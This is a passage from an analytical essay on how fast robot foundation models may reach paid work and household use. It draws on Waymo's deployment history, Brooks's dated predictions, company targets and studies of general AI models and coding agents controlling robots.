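With Weave's data, robots missed 42% fewer grasps per load of laundry, and remote staff stepped in half as often. At one laundromat the robot worked without help 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026).

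Comparing two versions of π0.6 isolates the effect of the customer's data, which makes it more informative than the usual comparison between an old model and a new one. Ultra, which packs warehouse orders, saw large improvements with each generation from π0 to π0.6, but Physical Intelligence changed the models as well as the data. Ultra's own data also made its robots faster, and RoboHorizon reports their speed as 165 items an hour. Ultra says that each time its staff step in, they produce data for the next model.

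Neither company says how much of this data came from paid work and how much from demonstrations. The tests also measured only whether each company's data helped its own robots, not whether Weave's laundry data made Ultra's robots better at packing. There is reason to doubt that it did, because Springenberg said that learning to press coffee did not help with folding boxes.

New sites can still take a long time to set up. Robot.com, which is developing a custom model with Physical Intelligence, has put nearly 40 wheeled humanoids to work for about a dozen customers. 智东西, citing Business Insider, reports that each deployment takes 8 to 12 weeks and that some tasks need 50 hours of new data. Robot.com expects its robots to work without help about 70% of the time at first. These numbers would make a good baseline for judging later deployments. If deployments for the next dozen customers each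 took four weeks and needed ten hours of new data, that would suggest that the company's earlier work was making new sites easier to set up.

Physical Intelligence's new service for outside developers could speed up this process. Its early users include more than a dozen companies, and its partners' robots do work as varied as packing orders and loading trucks with a wheel loader. But the loop the company describes still depends heavily on developers, who record demonstrations, train a model, test it, and use its failures to decide what to record next.

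Most of the money for this still comes from investors. The company still had no revenue in October 2026, when it was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at nearly double the $11.5 billion valuation of its previous round. Dina reports that launching the service had increased investors' interest. Investors can pay for a lot of data, but customers eventually have to pay for the cycle of deployment and improvement. Skild AI's revenue is better evidence of demand, although it doesn't show that Skild's robots improve from the work they do.

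### Why more robots may not mean more useful data

Amazon has enough robots to collect data on a much larger scale. Łysoń (2026), in *Amazon ma już milion robotów*, reports that the company has a million of them and wants to use their experience to train others. But many of these robots carry goods around warehouses, so their recordings contain little about how to pick things up. The Robot Report notes that Amazon expected DeepFleet, its AI system for the fleet, to improve the robots' travel times by 10%. That would save money without making robots better at handling objects.

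Amazon also runs a robot model with 62 billion parameters on 500 robots, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. The model is more than ten times the size of π0.6. If all 500 robots worked 16 hours a day and Amazon saved all the data, they would record almost one robot-year every day and overtake Ambi's total in less than a month. Amazon would then have enough hours of data, but it would still need enough variety in the work and an efficient way to tell good attempts from bad ones.

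Sales of humanoids are growing quickly too. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 shipments in the third quarter of 2026, about as many as manufacturers made in all of 2025. That brought the year's total to more than 38,000, far short of the 90,000 that Bank of America expects for 2026. But HumanoidMegaHub reports that theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth. A robot that entertains visitors may learn to walk through crowds, but it gets little practice handling objects.

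Factories provide more relevant experience but few useful statistics. The Swiss start-up Embodied AI reports 98% reliability in factory deployments, and Agility publishes a running total of Digit's working hours, but neither figure shows whether the robots are improving. AGCO, a farm-equipment maker, has agreed to use Digits in a Kansas factory in 2027. The agreement is a sign of demand, but as a first order it doesn't show whether customers buy again.

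### What chatbots suggest about the flywheel

Patel objects that even chatbots have no obvious flywheel. The objection has weight because chatbots have far more users than robots, so if use alone were enough to start a flywheel, chatbots should have had one first.

Levine replied that people already run such a loop for chatbots by looking at what a model does and then changing its behaviour. He told Patel that automating this is difficult because the developer has to turn a conversation into a signal that improves the model in the intended way, and the training can become unstable. He saw some practical advantages for robots, though he did not think they were fundamentally different. A person working beside a robot has a reason to help because they want the job to succeed. Robots can also often correct a mistake and learn from the correction.

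The AgiBot test supports part of this reply. Marking each attempt as a success or failure was enough to improve the robots, without anybody showing them what they should have done. But somebody had to mark every attempt. If a company needs more staff to judge attempts whenever it adds robots, it can only expand this kind of training as fast as it adds staff.

Levine's point that physical mistakes are easy to see also applies more to some jobs than to others. Nobody can see the wrong item inside a sealed parcel, for example. A warehouse could catch that mistake with a barcode scanner or a scale, and label thousands of attempts a day as successes or failures at almost no cost. Homes don't have such equipment, and their owners may not want to grade the robot's work every evening. Robots therefore seem likely to start improving automatically from their own work in warehouses well before they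 do in homes.

### What companies do not publish

No robot company appears to publish its intervention rate for the same task at the same site over several months. The autonomy rates for Ultra (96.4%), Weave (92%) and Robot.com (70%) are single figures that don't show change over time, and the companies may define autonomy differently. A falling intervention rate would be evidence of improvement only if the task stayed the same, because a company could also lower the rate by giving the robot easier orders.

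Companies that announce the size of their datasets also rarely say what share comes from paid work. In November 2025, Amin and colleagues wrote that robot foundation models still learned mainly from demonstrations that people had recorded, but the share from paid work may have changed considerably since then. These companies don't publish rates of repeat orders either. Ultra said in February that it was expanding towards hundreds of deployments, but did not say how many were for existing customers.

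For the later milestones, the most important evidence would be whether one customer's data improves the model's work for another. Physical Intelligence could find out with a test much like the one it ran for Weave, training one model with Weave's laundry data and one without, then comparing how well they pack Ultra's orders. If the laundry data helped, each new customer would make the model more useful to the next. If it didn't, even a huge fleet of warehouse robots might do little to speed the development of a robot that can run a home.

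## What self-driving cars and earlier robot predictions teach

Driverless taxis already operate in public, and California requires their operators to report some of the figures that robot companies don't publish. Patel cited these taxis as a warning in his interview with Levine. Google started its self-driving car project in 2009 and soon demonstrated impressive drives, but took far longer to build a working taxi service. If robots follow the same path, people could see a convincing household robot demonstrated in 2030 and still wait ten years to get one.

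### From Google's project to half a million rides a week

Google's project became Waymo. In October 2020, eleven years after the project began, Waymo opened rides without a safety driver to the public in Phoenix. General Motors' Cruise was the first to run a regular service in central San Francisco. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit. GM suspended the service late that year and disbanded Cruise in December 2024, as Brooks recounts.

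Waymo then grew quickly. According to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026), the company gave 15 million rides in 2025 and had given just over 20 million in total by February 2026. About three-quarters of those rides came in 2025, sixteen years after the project began. By October it operated in 15 American cities. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that it gave more than half a million rides a week in November.

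Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 11 November, California barred its driverless cars from freeways because several had driven into a closed construction zone and another had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. Waymo also isn't clearly profitable. The Alphabet division that contains Waymo and several other businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026.

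If robot foundation models followed Waymo's timetable, counting from RT-2 in July 2023, the public could use them from about 2034 and they would reach Waymo's present scale in about 2040. The starting point is debatable, because people worked on both technologies long before. The comparison best fits a robot that can do one chore in almost any home, because a driverless taxi also does one job in many places. Packing orders at a single bench is easier, and running a household is much harder.

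### How much help driverless cars still need

Waymo's remote staff advise its cars but don't steer them. When a car's software has low confidence in what to do, it sends them a question, and it can accept or reject the answer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 such staff on duty at any time in February, for 3,000 cars that drove over four million miles a week. If the cars averaged 15 miles an hour (an assumption), about 1,600 were moving at any moment, or 23 for each staff member on duty. That is somewhat better than the 16 robots per helper in the earlier example of a robot that fails on 2% of its actions. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 a time for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

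*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reported that seven driverless-vehicle companies, including Waymo, had refused to say how often remote staff step in. Data from California's utilities regulator gives a partial answer for Waymo, whose cars made 161,824 stops in which remote staff helped from July to September, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That is about four per 100 rides, or one every 200 miles.

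These stops may account for only a small part of the help the staff give. At California's rate, four million miles a week would produce about 20,000 stops, and 70 people on duty around the clock work nearly 12,000 hours a week. That is about 36 minutes of staff time per stop, far more than a quick answer should take. The staff presumably also handle many requests that don't lead to a stop, and some must be waiting in case demand surges.

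Waymo's cars needed help as often per mile as in the previous quarter, but collisions fell from 291 to 201 even though the cars drove 18% further. The cars can evidently become safer without needing less help, although one quarter is too short to establish a trend. Robot companies' customers would want to see figures for both collisions and help.

Demand for help from staff surged on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but some still waited for staff to confirm.

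Waymo (2026) says in a filing to the regulator that its cars coped for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed the usual number, and the company suspended the service 55 minutes later. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of which were ordinary traffic delays. After over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

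A car that stops to wait for an answer can cause a city as much trouble as one that has broken down. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency-services hotline 31 times, and emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had heard that Waymos were blocking emergency vehicles and asked the company to clear the streets, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). At a later hearing, Waymo apologised and agreed that the city relies too much on emergency crews to move disabled cars, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*.

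Waymo has since added a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer queries. A robot company could likewise correct its whole fleet at once, but it would first have to discover the problem. Waymo had run a public service for five years before it discovered this one.

### Levine's three replies

Levine's first reply to Patel was that machine perception was poor in 2009. Engineers could build a good demonstration but "hit a brick wall" when they tried to make the system work more generally. Today's networks handle unfamiliar situations much better. He added that this makes 2025 a better year to start than 2009, but does not make robots easier than cars.

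Waymo grew from six metropolitan areas in February to 15 cities in October, which fits his argument. But Waymo's cars, which also have modern perception, kept entering construction zones after the company took corrective action in May. Better perception probably shortens the early years of a project more than the later ones, when the remaining problems are rare and differ from one another.

Levine also argued that robots can learn by correcting their mistakes, whereas a car's mistakes are too dangerous. Most parents would let a child try washing the dishes alone but would want an instructor present when a teenager learns to drive. The AgiBot robots' improvement through practice supports this argument, which also helps explain why robots did their first paid task so soon after the new models appeared.

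The argument is weaker for a robot that runs a household without human help. Parents who trust a child with the dishes would not leave that child in charge of the house for six months. A home contains a stove, cleaning chemicals and perhaps a baby, and Levine accepts that some handling tasks are safety-critical. Cruise's history suggests that one serious injury could set back a household-robot company as badly as it can a robotaxi company.

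His last reply was that models now have some common sense, so they can foresee an accident without experiencing it. That may not be enough. When the traffic lights went dark, Waymo's cars already had the right rule but still requested confirmation, because the company had chosen caution in its early days. A company has to know that its software's guesses are reliable before it can let a machine act on them alone. Asking a person isn't completely safe either. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

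### Where handling objects is harder than driving

Levine told Patel that manipulation is in some ways "a much, much harder problem" than driving. A car mostly has to avoid touching things, while a robot has to touch them with the right amount of force. A car has a steering wheel, an accelerator and brakes, but π0 uses up to 18 numbers to describe a robot's movement. Any car with a human driver can also record exactly what a driverless car has to learn, because both use the same controls. A robot can't copy a recording of a person's hands as directly.

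Kitchens lack the lanes, signs and shared rules that roads have, and a household robot has to do hundreds of jobs in them, while a self-driving taxi does one. The robot can, however, work slowly, pause halfway through folding a shirt and start behind a fence, away from people. These advantages make it easier to begin paid work, but most disappear once a customer expects the robot to cook dinner by six o'clock with children in the room.

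### Brooks's one-sided predictions

Brooks published a list of dated predictions about cars, robots and spaceflight on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. In his August 2026 review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he declared seven more settled, some before their dates had arrived, which left 19 open.

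A prediction that an event will happen "no earlier than 2028" is correct if it happens in 2028, in 2060 or never. Someone who expects the event in 2030 could make the same prediction as someone who expects it in 2075, and either could make the prediction safer by naming an earlier year. For example, Brooks now considers his predictions about Mars "wildly optimistic", but he expects to mark them as "not wrong" because he gave only earliest dates.

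The earliest dates Brooks gave in 2018 were informative because companies were promising much faster progress. He predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. Hong counted 15 Waymo cities at the end of October 2026, so Waymo would have to add 35 more in the next 14 months to prove Brooks wrong, and it lists only 15 as next. But Waymo has expanded faster than Brooks expected for 2026, when he thought it would reach ten major cities.

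The few predictions that also have a latest date are a better test. Brooks said the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and language models did so in 2023. He was too optimistic in two other predictions. He expected tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, which will not happen, and he says his 2031 date for a city to ban human-driven cars from a large area is "in grave danger".

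Brooks may have been too pessimistic when he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo already appears to come close to offering one, depending on how strictly one reads "arbitrary". Brooks leaves the prediction open and argues that Waymo's cars aren't truly driverless, because people help them remotely. He agreed to count services with remote help for his 50-city prediction, though, and this didn't change the result. If he counted them here too, he might be wrong by six years or more.

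Brooks also admits he did not foresee how fast SpaceX would increase Falcon 9 launches. The rocket had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later, growth of about 38% a year. Hardware can spread quickly once it works reliably and has a customer, and SpaceX was its own customer for about half the launches.

### Whether Figure's test counts as a laboratory demonstration

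Brooks gave three earliest dates for a robot that can get around "just about any US home", with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps: 2026 for a laboratory demonstration, 2030 for an expensive product and 2035 for an affordable one. In August 2026 he wrote that no lab had demonstrated this, and that the homes in humanoid videos were film sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody in them. He concluded that the two product dates were "in real danger". Slow progress can't prove an earliest date wrong, so Brooks evidently also treats these years as rough estimates of when the products will arrive.

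A month later, Figure tested Helix 2.5 in 30 rented homes. The test addresses part of Brooks's complaint, because the homes were real and Figure counted the failures. But none of the three chores required the robot to climb stairs, and the homes may have been unusually tidy. Brooks's prediction is also about getting around, while Figure scored chores, and a robot that gets around a home well could still fail at a chore such as spreading a duvet.

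Figure's test is therefore a real advance but doesn't meet Brooks's description. A clearer case would be a robot that moves through randomly chosen, occupied homes that nobody has tidied first. Even if Figure's test did count, Brooks's prediction would still be correct, because the test took place in 2026, the earliest year he allowed.

### What companies promised and what happened

Company targets are often easier to check than Brooks's predictions, because they say when something will have happened.

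| Who and when | Target | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence, founded in 2024 | A commercially valuable robot in about five years | Met in about 2025, by Hausman's account |
| Levine, September 2025 | A robot doing useful work for real people in one or two years | Met by February 2026 |
| Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, January 2026 | The "ChatGPT moment for robotics" has arrived | No agreed test |
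| Elon Musk, January 2026 | Tesla sells its Optimus humanoid to the public by the end of 2027 | Not yet due; Musk reported early production in October |
| Waymo, February 2026 | More than 20 additional cities in 2026, including London and Tokyo | Probably missed; it had 15 cities in late October, all American |

The two targets that companies met early were modest, and the people who set them helped judge whether they had met them. Waymo's target is the only one here that calls for fast expansion by a deadline this year, and the company is well behind even though its technology works. It opened its service to everyone in three more cities on one day in October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), but it had already been carrying passengers in those cities for months.

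*An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Musk gave his date for Optimus sales at Davos. He had previously said that Optimus was already doing tasks on its own in Tesla's factories. Even if Tesla starts selling the robot by that date, the sales won't show that it is useful.

Huang's claim is the hardest to judge because it depends on what "ChatGPT moment" means. The public has not suddenly started using robots, but the claim is more defensible if the phrase means that researchers have found a method that works across many tasks. However, Physical Intelligence, which has reason to sound optimistic, called the current stage of robotics its "GPT-1 moment" in the same year.

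A robot demonstration can be many years ahead of any product, even when nobody has promised a release date. In 2019 an American car maker and a humanoid robot company released a video of a robot getting out of a van and carrying a parcel to a doorstep. The route had a wide pavement, one electric scooter in the way and three steps. Seven years later, Brooks wrote that robotics was "not that much closer" to making even this kind of delivery a reality.

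### A sceptical forecast that failed

Sceptics have also made confident predictions that turned out wrong. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, forecast that investment in humanoids would trail off because companies would struggle to find a product customers wanted. Investment instead roughly doubled, from $1.4 billion in 2024 to $3 billion in 2025, according to State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids*. Figure alone raised more than $1 billion, at a valuation 15 times what it had been 19 months earlier. Without that round, investment would still have risen by up to about 40%.

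State of AI attributes the mistake to confusing whether humanoids will work commercially with whether investors will keep funding the attempt. The report's doubts about customers may still prove right. Investors were betting that foundation models would turn robots into a general platform, and they didn't need to see many satisfied customers first.

Funding affects timelines because it pays for data, robots and time to fix failures. Waymo survived its long development because Alphabet and outside investors kept funding it, and it raised another $16 billion in February 2026. Sceptics who expect robot companies to run out of money before their robots are ready need a separate reason to think investors will stop funding them. For optimists, Figure's $39 billion valuation is evidence of what investors hope for, but only weak evidence of how soon a robot can keep house.

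## Whether progress in other kinds of AI will speed up robotics

Waymo's engineers did most of their work before AI could help much with research. AI now proves famous mathematical conjectures and writes most of the leading labs' code, so robots may take less time to develop than driverless cars did. Better vision-language models could give robot models a better starting point, AI agents could do much of the research, and models that predict video could replace some recordings from real robots.

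### Better vision-language models as a starting point

π0 started from a vision-language model. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether starting from a better one produces a better robot model. They turned 24 vision-language models into robot models by adding less than 1% new parameters to each, trained them all in the same way, and compared them in three simulators. Starting from a vision-language model consistently beat starting from random parameters. But a model's general ability was a poor guide to how well it controlled a robot, and the older Kosmos-2 beat the stronger Qwen2.5-VL in some tests.

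Extra training in skills such as pointing at objects or judging depth didn't reliably help either. The bottleneck was the part of the network that processes images, and results improved when the team trained that part on robot movements. So a model that gets better at mathematics won't necessarily get better at moving a gripper. However, the study used no real robots, and nearly all its models had 10 billion parameters or fewer.

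A large general model can also plan while a smaller one moves the arms. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested only the planning, by having language models use simple commands such as "drive" and "rotate" to direct a small wheeled robot that had to deliver butter. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the tasks, while people using the same commands completed 95%. When the person waiting for the butter had moved, every human operator noticed and asked where the person was, but no model did. A Google model with extra training for robots scored 27%. Each model had only five attempts per task, and the models are all now more than a year old.

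### General models that control robots directly

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general model that was unexpectedly good at controlling robot arms. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected the model to a cheap arm and some paintbrushes and asked for a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. The fifth version was a good likeness.

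Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks robot-control systems by their odds of beating π0, and general language models now hold the top two places. The leader's odds rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026, then more than ninefold in three months, to about 104 to 1. That ninefold rise took the leader from winning 92% of comparisons to winning 99%, a smaller change than the odds suggest. The share of benchmark tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time is easier to interpret. It rose from 17% to 25% in a year and then to 43% in three months.

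Precision tasks showed no measurable progress in the year to August, but the leader's odds on them then rose 21-fold. This is striking because Xu and colleagues found that extra demonstrations help least with precision. However, Playground also reports that robots are still slow and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

Toloka, a company that sells training data, tried Astra on a two-armed robot. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports that Astra succeeded 90% of the time on an object-selection test, compared with 30% for conventional control software. Each attempt cost about $5, which is what a warehouse worker paid $26 an hour earns in about 12 minutes.

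General models may also reduce the need for retraining. In *Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026), Astra studies a few demonstrations and writes down what each step should achieve, when to use it and how to check the result. It stores these steps for later tasks without further training of any network. The system succeeded 99.9% of the time on a standard set of simulated tasks and 92.4% on a version that varies the conditions. If real robots did as well, quick transfer would be much closer. Without demonstrations, Astra completed some tasks, but not reliably enough for the team to keep what it had done.

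A model can show knowledge in text and still fail to use it when controlling a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always responded well to written descriptions, but often misread their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot. One of the smaller models brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The team designed the situations to provoke failures, so that rate isn't an estimate of how often this would happen in a home. The results do suggest that the common sense Levine is counting on won't carry over automatically from text.

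### AI agents as robotics researchers

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an August 2025 experiment in which eight employees with little experience of robots tried to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. One team of four used Claude and the other did not. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team got a dog to fetch a ball on its own.

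Ten months later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the programming tasks with a newer Claude model working almost alone. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the model took 9 minutes 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team that had used Claude and 361 for the team that had not. These tasks included connecting to the robot dog's camera and its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with a laser. Claude still couldn't steer the dog precisely enough to push the ball home, and the experiment didn't test low-level control of the dog's legs.

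In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), including Goldberg, let coding agents run experiments on real two-armed robots. People first supplied a few minutes of recorded successes and failures and checked the agents' work. The agents then wrote software that judged each attempt and reset the scene, two jobs that people had to do in the AgiBot test. After that, the agents chose training methods, ran trials and revised the code without help.

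The robots succeeded 99% of the time at tasks such as putting pins into 4-millimetre holes and cutting a zip tie, but Xiao and colleagues allowed eight retries. If every try were independent, a robot with only a 40% chance of success on each would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in nine tries. Real retries aren't independent, because the robot can react to what went wrong, but the reported 99% still can't be compared with a first-try success rate. Simulation also made the work look easier than it was. All three agents taught a simulated robot to push a T-shaped block into position, but two of them failed with a real one.

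Agents can make better use of simulation by correcting it as they go. In *SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026), an agent builds a rough simulator from a photograph of the robot's workspace, invents tasks that expose weaknesses in its control code, and fixes them. It then gets five trials on the real robot, which take about ten minutes in total. After each trial, it corrects the simulator and uses it to test possible fixes to the code.

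The resulting code succeeded in 26 of 30 real trials of stowing plates, folding a towel and scanning barcodes, while no comparison method succeeded more than three times. This challenges Goldberg's doubts about simulated contact, because the simulator only had to be good enough to help the agent find a method. The team used one type of robot, and a person reset the scene between trials.

Hu and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence that better general models can improve robots. In simulated barcode scanning, replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-6 Astra raised the success rate from 67% to 82% with everything else unchanged. When the models had to write the control code without experimenting first, neither ever succeeded.

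Smaller models can do some of this work too. *CaP-X* (2026) describes a coding model with 7 billion parameters that practised in simulation and then directed a real arm. The arm lifted a cube 84% of the time and stacked cubes 76% of the time. The skill transferred because the model called the same ready-made vision and movement tools in both settings. A person or an agent still has to build such tools for a new job.

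### Video models as a substitute for robot data

The case for video models is weaker. Levine told Patel that researchers had hoped to build intelligent systems by predicting video before they tried predicting text, but text produced useful systems first. Patel relayed a possible reason from a Google DeepMind researcher: text already expresses ideas, while a video model may only learn to compress pixels, so training on video seems to do little for a language model's other abilities.

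World models have begun to help robots, as in π0.7's microwave test, but they still need robot data. Even the largest RoboJEPA model picked up and placed objects in only 27% of attempts on a real arm. If video models improved as quickly as language models have, they could close much of Goldberg's data gap, but these results don't show that they will.

### Moravec's paradox

Skills that people take for granted, such as seeing and picking things up, are hard for machines, while chess and calculus are often easier. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox, and Levine told Patel that it is the one thing to know about robotics. An AI's proof of a famous conjecture is therefore poor evidence that a robot will soon be able to empty a dishwasher. The robot dog results fit this pattern, since Claude did hours of programming in minutes but couldn't get the robot to nudge a ball across a room.

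However, the paradox describes which tasks have been hard for machines, and nobody can use it to calculate how long those tasks will stay hard. Astra's success with robot arms is evidence that a general model can improve at physical tasks quite suddenly.

### Why a robot can't simply use a larger model

A rough rule for the networks in VLAs shows how sharply model size, memory and reaction time conflict, the problem that Patel put to Levine:

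operations per decision ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens.

Suppose a model has 3 billion parameters and turns three camera images into 750 tokens. Each decision then takes about 4.5 trillion operations, or a tenth of a second on a chip that performs 45 trillion a second. On the same chip, a model ten times larger would take a second, and the original model would take about six seconds if it also processed a set of images from every second of the past minute. Both delays are longer than the roughly 0.4 seconds a cup takes to fall from a table to the floor.

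Engineers can save the results for earlier images instead of recomputing them, but those results take up memory on the chip. Levine told Patel that he would improve dexterity before the robot's memory, because someone doing a well-practised task, such as an Olympic swimmer, doesn't have to think back far. Folding a shirt may not require much memory either, but a robot that runs a household has to remember things like what is in the oven.

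The delay is severe when a large model chooses every movement. Hu and colleagues tried this with barcode scanning, and the robot spent over 50 times longer waiting for the model than moving. It never finished in the time allowed. Their own method instead calls the model once, for about 30 seconds, to write a program that the robot then runs. Nie and colleagues propose using the large model to work out a new task and a small, fast one to repeat it. Both approaches suit familiar work better than unpredictable work, because the robot may need the slow model again when something unexpected happens.

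### Experiments that have to wait for a robot

A computer can check a proof on its own, but testing whether a robot can fold a towel takes a physical trial. Suppose a robotics project takes a year, half of it spent on software and half on trials with robots. If AI speeds up the software half tenfold but not the trials, the project still takes 6.6 months, so it is less than twice as fast overall.

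Companies can shorten the trials by buying more robots, but with diminishing returns. Xiao and colleagues found that going from one robot to eight cut the time needed to learn the block-pushing task from about five hours to two. The robots spent much of that time idle while the agents read logs, wrote code and studied each other's results. Better simulation, as in SimEX, reduces the number of trials needed. Neither more robots nor better simulation can speed up a test of the unaided household, because showing that a robot can run a home for six months takes six months. Even if a breakthrough came instantly, companies would still have to build millions of robots.

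### What METR's growth rates imply

METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for software, mathematics and science questions were doubling every two to six months. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software, the closest of these domains to robotics, was doubling about every 20 months.

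This difference becomes very large over time. If a robot had an even chance of working for ten minutes without help, and that time doubled every 20 months, it would reach 80 minutes in five years. If it doubled every four months, it would reach more than seven months, long enough to count as running a household unaided.

The Tesla figure is rough because it relies on drivers' records of how far their cars went before they took over, and drivers may use the software mainly where they trust it. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead but lacked suitable data to include it. Computer use is a more hopeful comparison. Models' horizons on tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software and reasoning tasks, partly because the models clicked in the wrong place, but they were growing about as fast. Robotics could likewise start far behind and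 still improve about as fast.

General progress has since accelerated. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

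The finding covers one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Forecasters therefore can't simply halve their estimate of the wait for household robots. Faster general progress will help robots only to the extent that it gives robotics better base models and research agents.

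### Signs that robotics is catching up

Playground's figures suggest that this has begun, but they cover only three months, and a single release can cause a one-off jump. A time horizon for physical work would be a better measure. Testers would choose household and factory jobs of different lengths, time people doing them, and test real robots on them every few months. If the horizon doubled every few months for two years, robotics would be improving as fast as software.

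Repeating the SimEX comparison on real robots, changing only the general model, would also help. If each new model needed fewer trials or demonstrations to learn an unfamiliar job, general progress would clearly be helping robots learn. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a simulated test that could be a template. Each language model practises ten household and industrial tasks five times, keeps only its notes and code, and then has to work in rooms it hasn't seen.

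Playground projects that, if the recent pace holds, the best system will by late 2027 complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot test, within minutes and for about $12 each. At $26 an hour, $12 buys about 28 minutes of a person's work, so such a robot would save money only on jobs that take a person longer than that.

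## Why the estimated dates spread so widely

Playground's projection for late 2027 and Brooks's expectation that people will still do most manual work in 2050 can both be right, because a robot can pass a test decades before robots like it change the economy. Brooks thinks many bad predictions come from confusing the pace of research, hype, deployment and economic change. Self-driving cars show how far apart these can be. He heard a talk in 1987 about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich, rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012, and took a Waymo in San Francisco in summer 2026, when Waymos were still a tiny share of the city's cars. In 1987, any of those years could have been a correct prediction of when self-driving cars would arrive.

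### Forecasts sorted by milestone

The table groups the main forecasts by the milestone they come closest to. One is from Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, who, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Humanoid Robot Hype Outpaces Lab Reality* (2026), claimed in January that humanoids would match human ability within the year. Another is Figure's goal for 2026, which was to put a robot in an unfamiliar home and have it do useful work for days with minimal help, according to an investor's newsletter, *Figure’s General Purpose Robot*.

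| Closest milestone | Who and when | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| First paid task | Levine, September 2025 | In one or two years (met by February 2026) |
| Quick transfer | Metaculus, July 2026 | 74% chance of a cheap robot that learns tasks from video before 2030 |
| Unaided household | Figure, goal for 2026 | Days of useful work in an unfamiliar home |
| Unaided household | Levine, September 2025 | 2030 |
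| Unaided household | Metaculus, October 2025 | 2032 |
| Unaided household | Hurst, October 2026 | Useful work in homes in about 2036 |
| Unaided household | Lichtenberg, 2026 | Household humanoids in the 2040s |
| Most manual work | Huang, January 2026 | Human-level humanoids in 2026 |
| Most manual work | Head of Neura Robotics | Every physical task within two to five years |
| Most manual work | AI researchers, October 2023 | 2047 or 2116, depending on the wording |
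| Most manual work | Brooks, summer 2026 | After 2050 |

Levine and Brooks disagree less than it appears from their dates. Levine's 2030 estimate is only for a robot that can run one household, while Brooks's longest estimates are for humanoids that can take over any manual job, so they could both be right.

Goldberg's forecast of "not in 10 years" is harder to classify. He was answering a question about surgeons, which would group his answer with forecasts about most manual work, but as quoted in *Robots are not ready to steal our jobs*, he seems to mean humanoids in general. If so, he expects no household humanoid before 2035, and differs from Levine by at least five years.

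Leaving out Figure's goal, the dates for homes run from 2030 to the 2040s, while those in the whole table span half a century or more. But sorting the dates makes one disagreement larger. Hurst's 2036 is for useful work in homes, which is easier than running a home unaided, so he and Levine disagree by more than the six years between their dates. Sorting also doesn't explain why Huang and the head of Neura disagree with Brooks by decades about much the same thing.

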